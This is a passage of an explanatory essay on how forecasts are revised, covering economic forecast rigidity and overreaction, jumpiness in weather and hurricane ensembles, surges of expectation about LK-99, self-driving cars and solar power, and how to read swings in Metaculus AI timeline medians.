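When news arrives, the average of many economic forecasts usually moves too little, while individual forecasters usually revise too much. Economists learned this by testing whether revisions predict later revisions or errors. Meteorologists update their forecast for a given day every six to twelve hours, so they have been able to test directly whether forecasts that jump around are less accurate.

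### Do revisions predict later revisions?

The economist William Nordhaus studied successive forecasts of the same event, whereas most studies of economic forecasting compare forecasts of different events, such as each year's prediction of the next year's inflation. If a forecaster makes full use of the information in earlier forecasts, each revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. This is the martingale property applied to a quantity instead of a probability. For example, if forecasters who cut a growth forecast by 0.4 points cut it by another 0.2 points, on average, a quarter later, they could have cut it by 0.6 points at the start.

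Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, so cuts tended to follow cuts and rises to follow rises. If the forecasts had been efficient, only about half the correlations would have been positive. Forecasters of the same economy face the same surprises, so the 51 tests are probably not independent, but that can hardly explain such a one-sided result.

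*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions to four major forecasters' predictions and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasts absorbed news slowly, which is consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes. There were also hints that forecasters moved towards the consensus, as the theory of reputational herding predicts.

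Revisions can also be negatively correlated, with each tending to undo part of the last, as Clements (1997) discusses in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*. Clements also showed how to pool revisions across events, which helps because there are usually few events. For example, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, typically had 23 monthly forecasts of each event but only seven events.

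### Do revisions predict errors?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether revisions predict errors. Their method, which they published in its final form in 2015, is to fit this equation to past forecasts:

outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast).

If β is zero, the latest revision does not help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the revised forecast after an upward revision and lower after a downward one, so the forecast moved too little. If β is negative, the forecast moved too far.

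They mainly used the average inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey of about 40 people. For 1969 to 2010, they estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by 0.1 points, inflation typically came out 0.12 points above the new forecast.

The average can lag like this even if every forecaster is rational. Suppose all forecasters expect inflation of 2%, and the right forecast becomes 3%. Each of them sees only a private, noisy signal of the change, and correctly gives it a weight of 0.4 and her old forecast a weight of 0.6. The noise cancels out across many forecasters, so the average forecast covers 40% of the change at first. If they use the same weights every quarter and nothing else happens, the average moves like this:

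| | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (%) | 2.000 | 2.400 | 2.640 | 2.784 |
| Latest revision (points) | | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.144 |
| Remaining error (points) | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 |

The remaining error is always 1.5 times the latest revision, so β is (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5. Each revision is also 60% of the one before it, which is the kind of correlation Nordhaus found. The two tests therefore detect the same lag, but Nordhaus's can be run before anyone knows the outcome.

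The formula is β = (1 − G)/G, where G is the weight forecasters put on new information, so the estimate of 1.23 implies that G is about 0.45. The same formula holds if forecasters see the news perfectly but only a share G of them update each quarter. In that case, forecasters update every six to seven months on average.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found a lag among consumers and in financial-market measures of expected inflation. Pooled forecasts of five variables in twelve industrialised countries gave almost the same β. In *What can survey forecasts tell us about informational rigidities?*, they found that after particular economic shocks, the error in the average forecast takes six months to a year to halve. This is slower than the regression implies, since an average that closes 45% of the gap each quarter would halve its error in three to four months.

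The lag could also come from forecasters who see the news clearly but don't want clients to see them revise too often. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same equation results if a forecaster weighs accuracy against a penalty for large revisions, and β then measures the size of the penalty. Consumers also lag, though they have no clients, which suggests that reputation isn't the whole explanation.

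The lag varies over time. It shrank through the volatile 1970s, was smallest around 1983–84, and grew again as the economy became calmer. It also shrinks a few quarters into a recession. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, forecasters made large revisions with no important lag, probably because people notice a dramatic event sooner than a gradual change in the economy.

### Why individuals can overreact while the average lags

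Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on the average forecast and on individual forecasters, using 22 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey of major financial institutions. For the average forecast, β was positive in 17 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in nine. For individuals, it was negative in 14 series and significantly so in eight. The table gives some of the estimates from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

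| Variable | β for the average | β for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

For nominal GDP, the average forecast moves too little and individual forecasts move too much, which is the most common pattern. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, both the average and individual forecasts move too little. For federal government spending, even the average forecast moves too much.

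The example with a weight of 0.4 explains only half of this pattern. When a forecaster's signal is a point above her old forecast, on average 0.4 points of that gap are real and 0.6 are noise. She revises by 0.4 points, so her revision doesn't predict her error, and β for individuals is zero. Averaging across forecasters removes the noise, so the average gap is entirely real, but the average revision covers only 40% of it.

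To make β negative for individuals, each forecaster has to give her signal more weight than it deserves. Bordalo and colleagues explain this by a tendency to exaggerate the chance of whatever the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the example, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which has two effects:

- **Individuals:** After a surprise of one point, a forecaster revises by 0.6 points when only 0.4 are real. She overshoots by 0.2 points on average, so β is −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33.
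- **The average:** It covers 60% of the true change and still has 40% to go, so β is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

The average lags as long as the exaggerated weight stays below 1. If the private signals were good enough to justify a weight of 0.8, a 50% exaggeration would raise it to 1.2, and the average would overshoot by a fifth.

The average also stops lagging when everyone sees the same signal. Suppose the government publishes a noisy early estimate that should get a weight of 0.4, and every forecaster gives it 0.6. Averaging can't remove the noise, because it is the same for everyone. The average then overreacts as much as each individual does, with a β of −0.33. Bordalo and colleagues prove more generally that the average lags less as more of the information becomes public. They suggest this is why the average shows little lag for long-term interest rates, where all forecasters watch the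 same market prices.

Random errors in the data could also produce a negative β for individuals, because a typo that raises a forecast also raises the revision and lowers the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast). To avoid this, Bordalo and colleagues tested whether revisions of a forecast for one quarter predict errors in the forecast for another, and individuals still overreacted. Forecasters might also exaggerate to stand out, as they would in a contest with one winner, but they have little reason to do this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters because their answers are anonymous.

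Researchers still disagree about whether individuals overreact. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper by Fuhrer found that individual respondents underreacted to new information in the same US survey, a European survey of professionals and a survey of American consumers.

More recent work questions whether either pattern is stable. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* describes how Roman Frydman and a co-author re-examined average US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and found that the relation between errors and revisions had changed over time. A single β for the whole period therefore averages years when forecasters lagged a lot with years when they lagged little, so it may mislead anyone who uses it to adjust the next forecast. The gain from adjusting would be small in any case. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that correcting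 consensus forecasts for the lag would have reduced mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

### Do trends in weather forecasts continue?

Weather forecasters have long used a rule of thumb that resembles Nordhaus's result. If each of the last few computer forecasts for Saturday was colder than the one before, they expect Saturday to be colder than the latest forecast. The rule is hard to test because weather centres keep changing their models, so Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, ran one unchanging version of a US model over 23 years of past weather and compared its temperature forecasts for selected places with what happened on 2,070 winter days. The trend across successive forecasts was of little use for predicting the outcome, and the size of the disagreement between them was only weakly related to the size of the latest forecast's error.

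Economic forecasts probably differ from weather forecasts because people revise them starting from their last published number. A weather model starts each run from a new estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and nobody blends its forecast for Saturday with the one made yesterday.

Counting how often successive forecasts trend or reverse can show whether forecasters revise too little or too much. In *Forecast Jumpiness*, from a training course at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Hewson (2017) gave the rule that three successive forecasts will form a trend half the time and reverse direction half the time. We expect this if successive changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down. Forecasters who adjust slowly will produce more trends. If each forecast were a guess independent of the previous one, the second of the three would be the highest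 or lowest two times in three, so reversals would be more common than trends.

### Do jumpy weather forecasts turn out worse?

Weather centres run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions, and use the share of runs in which a storm forms as the probability of a storm. Successive sets of runs, called ensembles, sometimes disagree sharply. Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, describe a case from February 2008 in which successive ECMWF forecasts for the same day alternated between a ridge of high pressure over the UK and a flow from the west.

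They then measured how often this happened in two and a half years of forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office. They counted a jump whenever a forecast for an area of north-western Europe changed by more than half the typical amount from one run to the next. To see whether jumps went with errors, they sorted nine summer months of ECMWF forecasts by their number of consecutive jumps in alternating directions, from zero to three. The number of jumps was only weakly related to the error. The spread of the ensemble, meaning how far its runs differed from each other, predicted the error well.

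*Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question for the paths of tropical storms and hurricanes. It uses 139 cases from 2019 to 2021, each with at least six successive forecasts of where a storm would be at a given time. The forecasts came from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). The table shows how four quantities correlate with forecast error. The first two correlations use forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, and the other two use whole sequences of forecasts.

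| Correlation with error | ECMWF | Met Office | NCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the latest change | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.42 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| Spread of the ensemble | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Average change over the sequence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Back-and-forth change over the sequence | −0.30 | −0.01 | −0.30 |

The average change is more closely related to error than the back-and-forth change is, because it includes the correction of bad early forecasts. A sequence that starts 300 km from the truth and steadily approaches it has large changes and a large average error. Large revisions were associated with poor accuracy in the geopolitical tournament for the same reason. The measure of back-and-forth change subtracts the distance between the first and last forecasts, so it mostly captures reversals, and sequences with more reversals were no less accurate.

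Richardson and colleagues conclude that people should not be more confident in a forecast because successive forecasts agree. They report that the ensemble's average position shifts sideways by an average of 80 to 90 km between a forecast issued five days ahead and the update twelve hours later. ECMWF's typical error in that direction at five days is about 175 km, so a shift of 80 km is normal.

Across all cases, the average change from one ensemble to the next roughly equalled the improvement in the forecast's score. This is the storm-position equivalent of Augenblick and Rabin's rule for probabilities. The match was close at every range for ECMWF and at short range for the other two centres, so on average these ensembles changed about as much as they should.

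The jumps came mostly from the forecasting systems, not the weather. Between 22 and 24 August 2020, ECMWF's forecasts of Hurricane Laura alternated between the western and central Gulf coast, but the other two centres' forecasts did not reverse nearly as much. Across the 139 cases, those with the most reversals at one centre were almost never extreme at another. NCEP's ensemble was the jumpiest until September 2020, when NCEP increased the number of runs from 21 to 31 and changed the model so that the runs differed more. After that, the three centres no longer differed significantly in jumpiness. Forecasts from an ensemble with few runs change by chance, and too little spread makes each new forecast overconfident.

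Forecasts can even be jumpier where they are better. In *Skill and Consistency of ECMWF Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Genesis*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that a storm would form, which is closer to the forecasts on Metaculus or Polymarket. They followed ECMWF's probability for each of 97 named storms from 2019 to 2023 through 17 forecasts, from nine days before the storm formed to one day before. The jumpiest forecasts were for the central and eastern Atlantic, where the ensemble was more skilful, and for storms that it had detected early.

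A forecast that stays near zero until the last day never jumps, but it gives no useful warning. Suppose a storm forms after one forecaster gives 2% five times in a row and another gives 5%, 40%, 15%, 60% and 90%. Their average Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.43, so the jumpy forecaster does much better. If the storm had not formed, the steady forecaster would have done better. The analysis of jumpiness covered only storms that formed. It shows that a jumpy series can be more skilful, but not how often a jump towards a storm is a false alarm.

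### Which results apply to an online crowd?

Economists found that the average forecast lags among forecasters who can't see each other's current answers, such as members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. People on Metaculus or Polymarket can see the community forecast, so it should catch up faster unless they anchor on it.

The average forecast tends to lag when people hold private evidence but can overshoot when they all read the same headline. The economists' results are therefore a poor reason to expect a swing after a widely reported announcement to continue. They also don't show that it will reverse, because people can underreact to strong public evidence, as Kalshi's basketball traders did.

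The weather results apply less directly to human forecasters, who remember and defend their earlier forecasts. In *Jumpiness*, ECMWF advises the people who turn its model output into public forecasts to avoid sudden changes, since the next run may revert, and notes that customers dislike jumpy forecasts. A forecaster who follows this advice after every run will publish smoother forecasts than the evidence warrants, and successive revisions will then tend to go in the same direction. Human crowds' forecasts also change for reasons that don't apply to weather models, such as newcomers arriving or people copying each other. Reversals in a human crowd may therefore still be harmful, even though reversals in storm forecasts aren't linked to error.

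The spread of a human crowd's forecasts is also a less reliable warning than the spread of a weather ensemble. Meteorologists check that an ensemble's average spread matches its average error, and they change the model when it doesn't. Nobody does this for a group of volunteers, and social influence can narrow the spread of their forecasts, as it did in the Zurich experiment.

Researchers could still apply the storm researchers' method to online crowd forecasts. Using the histories of many resolved Metaculus questions, they could separate each forecast's net change from its back-and-forth change and see which one goes with a worse score. They would need to group questions by starting probability, because it affects both how much a sound forecast moves and how well it scores.

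This requires many outcomes. Hamill could check forecasts against thousands of days of weather. Economists had about forty years of quarterly inflation forecasts, and their 95% confidence interval for β still ran from roughly 0.25 to 2.2. For questions that will stay open for decades, analysts can only compare forecasts with each other, as Nordhaus did. They should measure the average size of the changes that follow a revision, not how often those changes go in the same direction as the revision, because sound forecasts of questions with deadlines tend to drift.

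## What followed past surges of expectation about a technology?

Some surges of expectation reversed within days, and others turned out to be too small. In the summer of 2023, market odds that a new material was a room-temperature superconductor jumped and then collapsed in little more than a week. Forecasts of solar power rose for years and were still too low. In the mid-2010s, executives gave dates for self-driving cars that were too early, but the pessimism that followed was also excessive.

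### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance and expels magnetic fields. Known superconductors work only in extreme cold or under enormous pressure. On 22 July 2023, a Korean team posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. The recipe looked simple, so laboratories around the world began making samples.

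Forecasters were soon answering three different questions about LK-99. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) concerned only the first attempt. Manifold's main market, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025* (2023), required a convincing demonstration of zero resistance, a phase change and the expulsion of magnetic fields. Polymarket asked whether independent researchers would replicate the results at least twice by the end of 2023.

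| Date (2023) | Evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Preprints and videos from the Korean team, a first theoretical paper | Metaculus 10% |
| 1 August | Berkeley simulation, video of a levitating flake from Wuhan | Polymarket above 50% |
| 2 August | Physicists debate the simulation | Manifold about 33% |
| About 4 August | Korean experts call the evidence insufficient | Polymarket 26% |
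| 9 August | An impurity explains the drop in resistance | Manifold and Polymarket about 10% |
| 28 August | Dozens of replication efforts have found no superconductivity | Markets at 5–10% |

The jump on 1 August came within hours of a paper by Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to investingLive's *Superconductor optimism grows as scientists find more signs that it's real* (2023). Griffin had simulated LK-99 and found flat bands, in which many electrons share nearly the same energy. Flat bands are common in high-temperature superconductors. But they appeared in LK-99 only if copper atoms replaced lead atoms in a particular position, and the simulation showed that copper would more easily go into a different one.

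To justify a rise from 33% to 50%, the simulation must be twice as likely to show flat bands if LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor as if it isn't. At most half of similar materials that aren't room-temperature superconductors could then show flat bands. In *My current LK99 questions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a physicist with a doctorate in simulating materials replied that many materials with flat bands superconduct only at around −250 °C, and some don't superconduct at all. He called the result very weak evidence in favour.

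On the day Polymarket went above 50%, Metaculus resolved its question as No because the first independent replication attempt had failed. Harris (2023) reports in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* that an early Indian sample was weakly magnetic and one from Beijing behaved like a semiconductor. Traders were pushing the price up because of a calculation, while the first measurements suggested that LK-99 was not a superconductor. Believers could reply that these laboratories had made the material badly, since the recipe left out important details.

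The price then fell as the alternative explanations improved. A group at Peking University found that their levitating flakes were slightly ferromagnetic, like iron, which was enough to explain the levitation that had seemed the strongest evidence. Another Beijing group traced the sharp drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity in the original samples that changes its structure at about 385 K (112 °C), so superconductivity was no longer needed to explain the results. *Links For August 2023* (2023), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported the impurity finding and a fall on Manifold and Polymarket from the high 30s to about 10% within a week. Manifold's market resolved No in January 2025.

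Saleem argued in *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor* that the market had fallen too far at 26%, because at least five replications had succeeded and a market with only about $1 million in bets was easy to manipulate. But most of those replications used tiny samples, and partial levitation can have causes other than superconductivity.

### Was the LK-99 crowd badly calibrated?

The forecast moved away from the eventual outcome when it rose on 1 August, and back toward it when it fell. A forecast of 50% had a Brier score of 0.25, one of 26% scored 0.07, and one of 10% scored 0.01. But a single outcome can't show that 50% was unreasonable.

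The total movement wasn't suspicious either. Going from 50% to 26% to 10% to 0% gives a belief movement of about 0.09, while the expected movement for a sound forecast that starts at 50% is 0.25. More frequent readings would add to the 0.09.

The case against the crowd rests on who was betting and why. On 31 July, Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* had taken heart from the fact that Manifold and Polymarket were within a point of each other. Four weeks later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander concluded that the markets had been "dumb" and had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. He gave three reasons:

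- He had bet against LK-99 himself, and won.
- The physicists he most respected were very sceptical throughout.
- The largest No bets on Manifold came from people with good forecasting records, and the largest Yes bets came from people without them.

The first reason is weak, since anyone who bets No on a 40% contract should win 60% of the time. The third is stronger, because most of these people had earned their reputations before LK-99 appeared. Real money didn't help much, since prices on Polymarket and Kalshi rose at least as high as on Manifold.

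The trader who made the largest profit on the market, a Manifold employee writing as akrolsmir, agreed that it had been "consistently overoptimistic". He blamed newcomers from Twitter, who outweighed experienced traders for about a week. Yes traders outnumbered No traders two to one, and the No traders kept the price down only by betting about three times as much each. He says the price stayed well below 40%, whereas Alexander puts the peak in the 40s, so the size of the error is uncertain.

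The price also drew in people whose trades then moved it. Manifold told its investors that LK-99 had brought 277,000 visitors in 30 days, and that changes in the probability had become news in themselves. One commenter on Erik Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, argued that the extra trading had made the forecast worse than the one in an earlier, quieter market on a scientific paper. Others replied that the people who bet on the hype lost their money and the price corrected within weeks. They also warned that the outcome looks more obvious now than it did then, when many experts thought the claim plausible enough to test.

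Part of the fall probably corrected an overreaction, because the price dropped sharply before anyone published the copper sulphide explanation. But more failed replications and the Korean experts' verdict came out in the same few days, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to people reassessing old evidence and how much to new evidence.

### Self-driving cars

Expectations about self-driving cars surged over years, not days, and the best-known forecasts came from companies. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing services in 2021. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. In October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

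Self-driving cars did not arrive on schedule. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon they would arrive. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions, and in October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company they had jointly funded. That month, *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran an article arguing that self-driving cars were going nowhere after $100 billion of investment.

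The drop in expectations also went too far. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, 250,000 by April 2025, and over 400,000 across six US metropolitan areas by early 2026. But California suspended the permits of its rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

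The 2016 forecasts were more accurate than the pessimism of 2022 on some questions and less accurate on others. A 2016 prediction that the public could hail a driverless car somewhere in the US by 2021 was right, but a prediction that most ride-hailing trips would be driverless by then was badly wrong. The pessimists of 2022 were right that the promised dates had been too early, but wrong if they thought progress had stopped.

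These were also not community forecasts. A chief executive who is raising money or hiring engineers has reasons to give an early date, and no scoring rule penalises a missed one. Machine-learning researchers were more cautious at the height of the surge. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, their median date for AI that could drive a truck better than a person was 2027. So a surge in headlines and company targets can be much larger than the change in what an informed crowd expects.

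### Solar power

Forecasts of solar capacity kept rising, and actual capacity kept exceeding them. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016.

Cost forecasts had the same fault. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, made with the large models that inform climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, a rate that reduces costs by 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

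As in the economic forecasts that Nordhaus studied, rises in the projections tended to follow earlier rises. Each one brought the projection closer to the truth but left it too low, so anyone who dismissed it as hype and went back to the older number would have done worse. The IEA objects to this use of its figures because it considers them scenarios that show where particular policies would lead, not forecasts. Part of the gap between projections and outcomes did arise because governments adopted stronger policies. This defence is weaker for costs, because the models used much slower rates of progress than solar panels had already shown for decades.

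Solar is a poor match for a sudden swing on a prediction platform, because expectations rose over many years and the evidence arrived steadily.

### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Many people interpret surges like these through the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. Gartner's yearly chart places emerging technologies along a single curve with five stages. A breakthrough triggers interest, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity".

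If technologies reliably followed this curve, a surge of expectation would be evidence that the forecast was too high. A crowd that forecast well would allow for the trough and never reach the peak. The curve therefore describes a kind of miscalibration in which people first overreact and then overcorrect.

Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. *The hype cycle model* (2016), by Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies. In the same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved from start to finish roughly as the curve predicts. Many appeared on the charts only once.

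*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Many others become widely used without a period of disappointment. Of those that do go through one, about six in ten never recover.

These counts depend on judgement because there is no standard measure of expectations. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve themselves, and a technology that drops off the chart may have failed, merged with another or been renamed. But only very large classification errors could turn a fifth into a majority. LK-99 doesn't fit the curve because it peaked and never recovered. Solar projections had no general trough. Self-driving cars fit it best, although most of the companies that recovered had not made the boldest promises.

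The curve is also hard to use during a surge, because a peak can be identified only afterwards. Manifold's LK-99 price peaked in the week of 2 August 2023, but a chart from that day would have looked much the same whether the price was about to fall to zero or rise to 100%.

### Which surges do people remember?

People call a surge of expectation "hype" mainly when it ends in disappointment, and they remember a justified surge as part of the technology's ordinary history. A list of famous hypes will therefore consist almost entirely of failures, whatever share of surges actually fail.

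Suppose 100 technologies have surges of expectation, and 40 of the surges prove justified. Years later, people remember half of the 60 failed surges but only a tenth of the 40 justified ones. They then remember 30 failures and four successes, so 88% of the surges they remember ended badly, compared with 60% of all the surges.

Commenters on Hoel's newsletter compared LK-99, a claimed room-temperature superconductor, with cold fusion, which two chemists in Utah claimed in 1989 and which failed replication. Roots of Progress (2023), a newsletter about technology, pointed out that the last three discoveries of high-temperature superconductivity had also been unexpected. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported possible superconductivity in an unusual ceramic. Within about a year, two other groups had established it in a related material at above 90 K, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen.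 In a column quoted in the forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, the chemist Derek Lowe expected the LK-99 claim either to fail very quickly or to be quickly vindicated, as the 1987 discoveries had been.

Lowe also wrote that every claim of room-temperature superconductivity so far had failed on closer inspection, a success rate of zero. The rate was well above zero among surprising new families of superconductors, but that group is made up largely of claims that survived. The sensible starting probability for LK-99 therefore depends on which earlier claims we compare it with.

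Gartner's charts partly avoid this problem because analysts chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, so Mullany's count is more informative than a list of famous bubbles. But Gartner lists technologies already attracting attention, and Mullany found that it had missed some that became important. Records on forecasting platforms could provide a better sample, since they include questions that nobody remembers. A widely read blog published an "autopsy" of LK-99 because the market price had been high and the outcome was No. A market that jumped to 50% on a true claim and then rose to 100% would have been much less likely to get one.

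## What does a jump of several years in an AI timeline mean?

A jump of several years in an AI timeline often reflects a change of only ten or twenty percentage points in the probability that AI will reach a given level of ability by a given date. The timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that level, usually quoted as a median date. The median also moves later as time passes without this happening. It can jump when a few dozen new forecasters join, or appear to jump when people compare forecasts of two different milestones.

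### Two questions on Metaculus

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when a single system would first have a range of abilities typical of a college graduate. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the criteria include solving the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A stricter question, opened in August 2020, also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which people try to expose it as a machine, and to assemble a car from a demonstration or written instructions.

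The Decoder reported that the median on the weaker question had moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 "about a year ago", and then to January 2026. The January 2026 reading dates from spring or early summer 2023, because the article mentions GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The October 2042 reading probably dates from early April 2022, because Leong reported on 12 April that the median had just dropped six years to 2036 (*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, 2022). A commenter there noted the low of 2020 and the high of 2021. The other early readings come from two blog posts, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) and New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and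 AGI in 10* (2023). The readings from 2025 onwards are Metaculus's own.

| Date of reading | Median, weaker question | Median, stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
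| Spring or early summer 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| By late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Neither question has resolved. On the stricter one, the timeline lengthened in 2025 and shortened by almost exactly the same amount in 2026. The median was 4 April 2030 in early 2025 and 15 April 2030 in early December 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reported that in February 2026 the crowd gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, with both dates two years later than they had been a year earlier.

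Changes of a few months in these medians mean little. According to New Savanna, the weaker question's median moved from November 2032 to 14 June 2032 in less than three hours on the afternoon of 19 April 2022.

### From dates to probabilities

Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year. Raising that chance from 2% to 3.5% moves the median date, when the total chance reaches 50%, from 35 years away to 20. But the chance that the event happens within ten years rises only from 18% to 30%.

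| Chance each year | Years until the median date | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10% |
| 2% | 35 | 18% |
| 3.5% | 20 | 30% |
| 7% | 10 | 52% |
| 14% | 5 | 78% |

A jump in years exaggerates the change in a forecast most when the date is far away. Raising the annual probability from 1% to 2% moves the median 34 years earlier and raises the ten-year probability by nine percentage points, while raising it from 7% to 14% moves the median only five years earlier but raises the ten-year probability by 26 points. The percentage by which the wait shrinks is therefore a better guide to the size of a change than the number of years.

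Real forecasts don't assume a constant yearly chance, but those on Metaculus come fairly close to that pattern. In late October 2025, the median on the stricter question was about seven and a half years away. A constant yearly chance with that median would put the 25th percentile in December 2028 and the 75th in early 2041. The crowd's percentiles were October 2028 and June 2045, so it gave somewhat more weight to very late dates.

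By this measure, some of the swings were large. The median wait on the stricter question fell from about 35 years in April 2022 to about eight and a half years in spring 2023, equivalent to the yearly chance rising from 2% to about 8% and the ten-year chance from 18% to 56%. The weaker question's median moved from 2042 to 2033 within about a week in April 2022, equivalent to the ten-year chance rising from 29% to 47%.

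The swing of 2025 and 2026 was smaller. In early 2025, the crowd gave a 50% chance that someone would announce a general AI system by April 2030. Interpolating between the quartiles of late October 2025 gives about 35% for the same date, and by December 2026 the probability was back to 50%. So when the timeline lengthened by three years and then shortened by three, the probability fell and then rose by about 15 points. These two changes produce a belief movement of about 0.045, while a sound forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. More frequent readings would add to the 0.045, but the swing alone is well within what a rational forecaster might do.

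### Medians slip when nothing happens

If a forecaster in 2026 gives an event a 3.5% chance of happening each year, her median date is about 20 years away, in 2046. If the event hasn't happened by 2036 and she has learned nothing else, her median moves to 2056, even though she still gives the event the same chance each year.

The martingale property holds for her average date but not for her median. Her average wait is 1/0.035, or 28.6 years. Over the next year, there is a 96.5% chance that the event doesn't happen and her average date moves one year later, and a 3.5% chance that it happens and the date moves 27.6 years earlier, so the expected change is zero. Her median also moves one year later if the event doesn't happen, but it moves only 19 years earlier if the event does, so on average it moves about 0.3 years later every year. An observer who applied the martingale test to her medians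 would wrongly conclude that she was biased.

Part of the 2025 lengthening probably came from time passing without a general AI system. In early 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of such a system by October 2026, so it may have given about 10% to one by late October 2025. When that date passed with no announcement, the median of the remaining 90% was the date by which the old forecast had given a 55% chance, in about 2031. So about one year of the three-year lengthening would have happened without any news.

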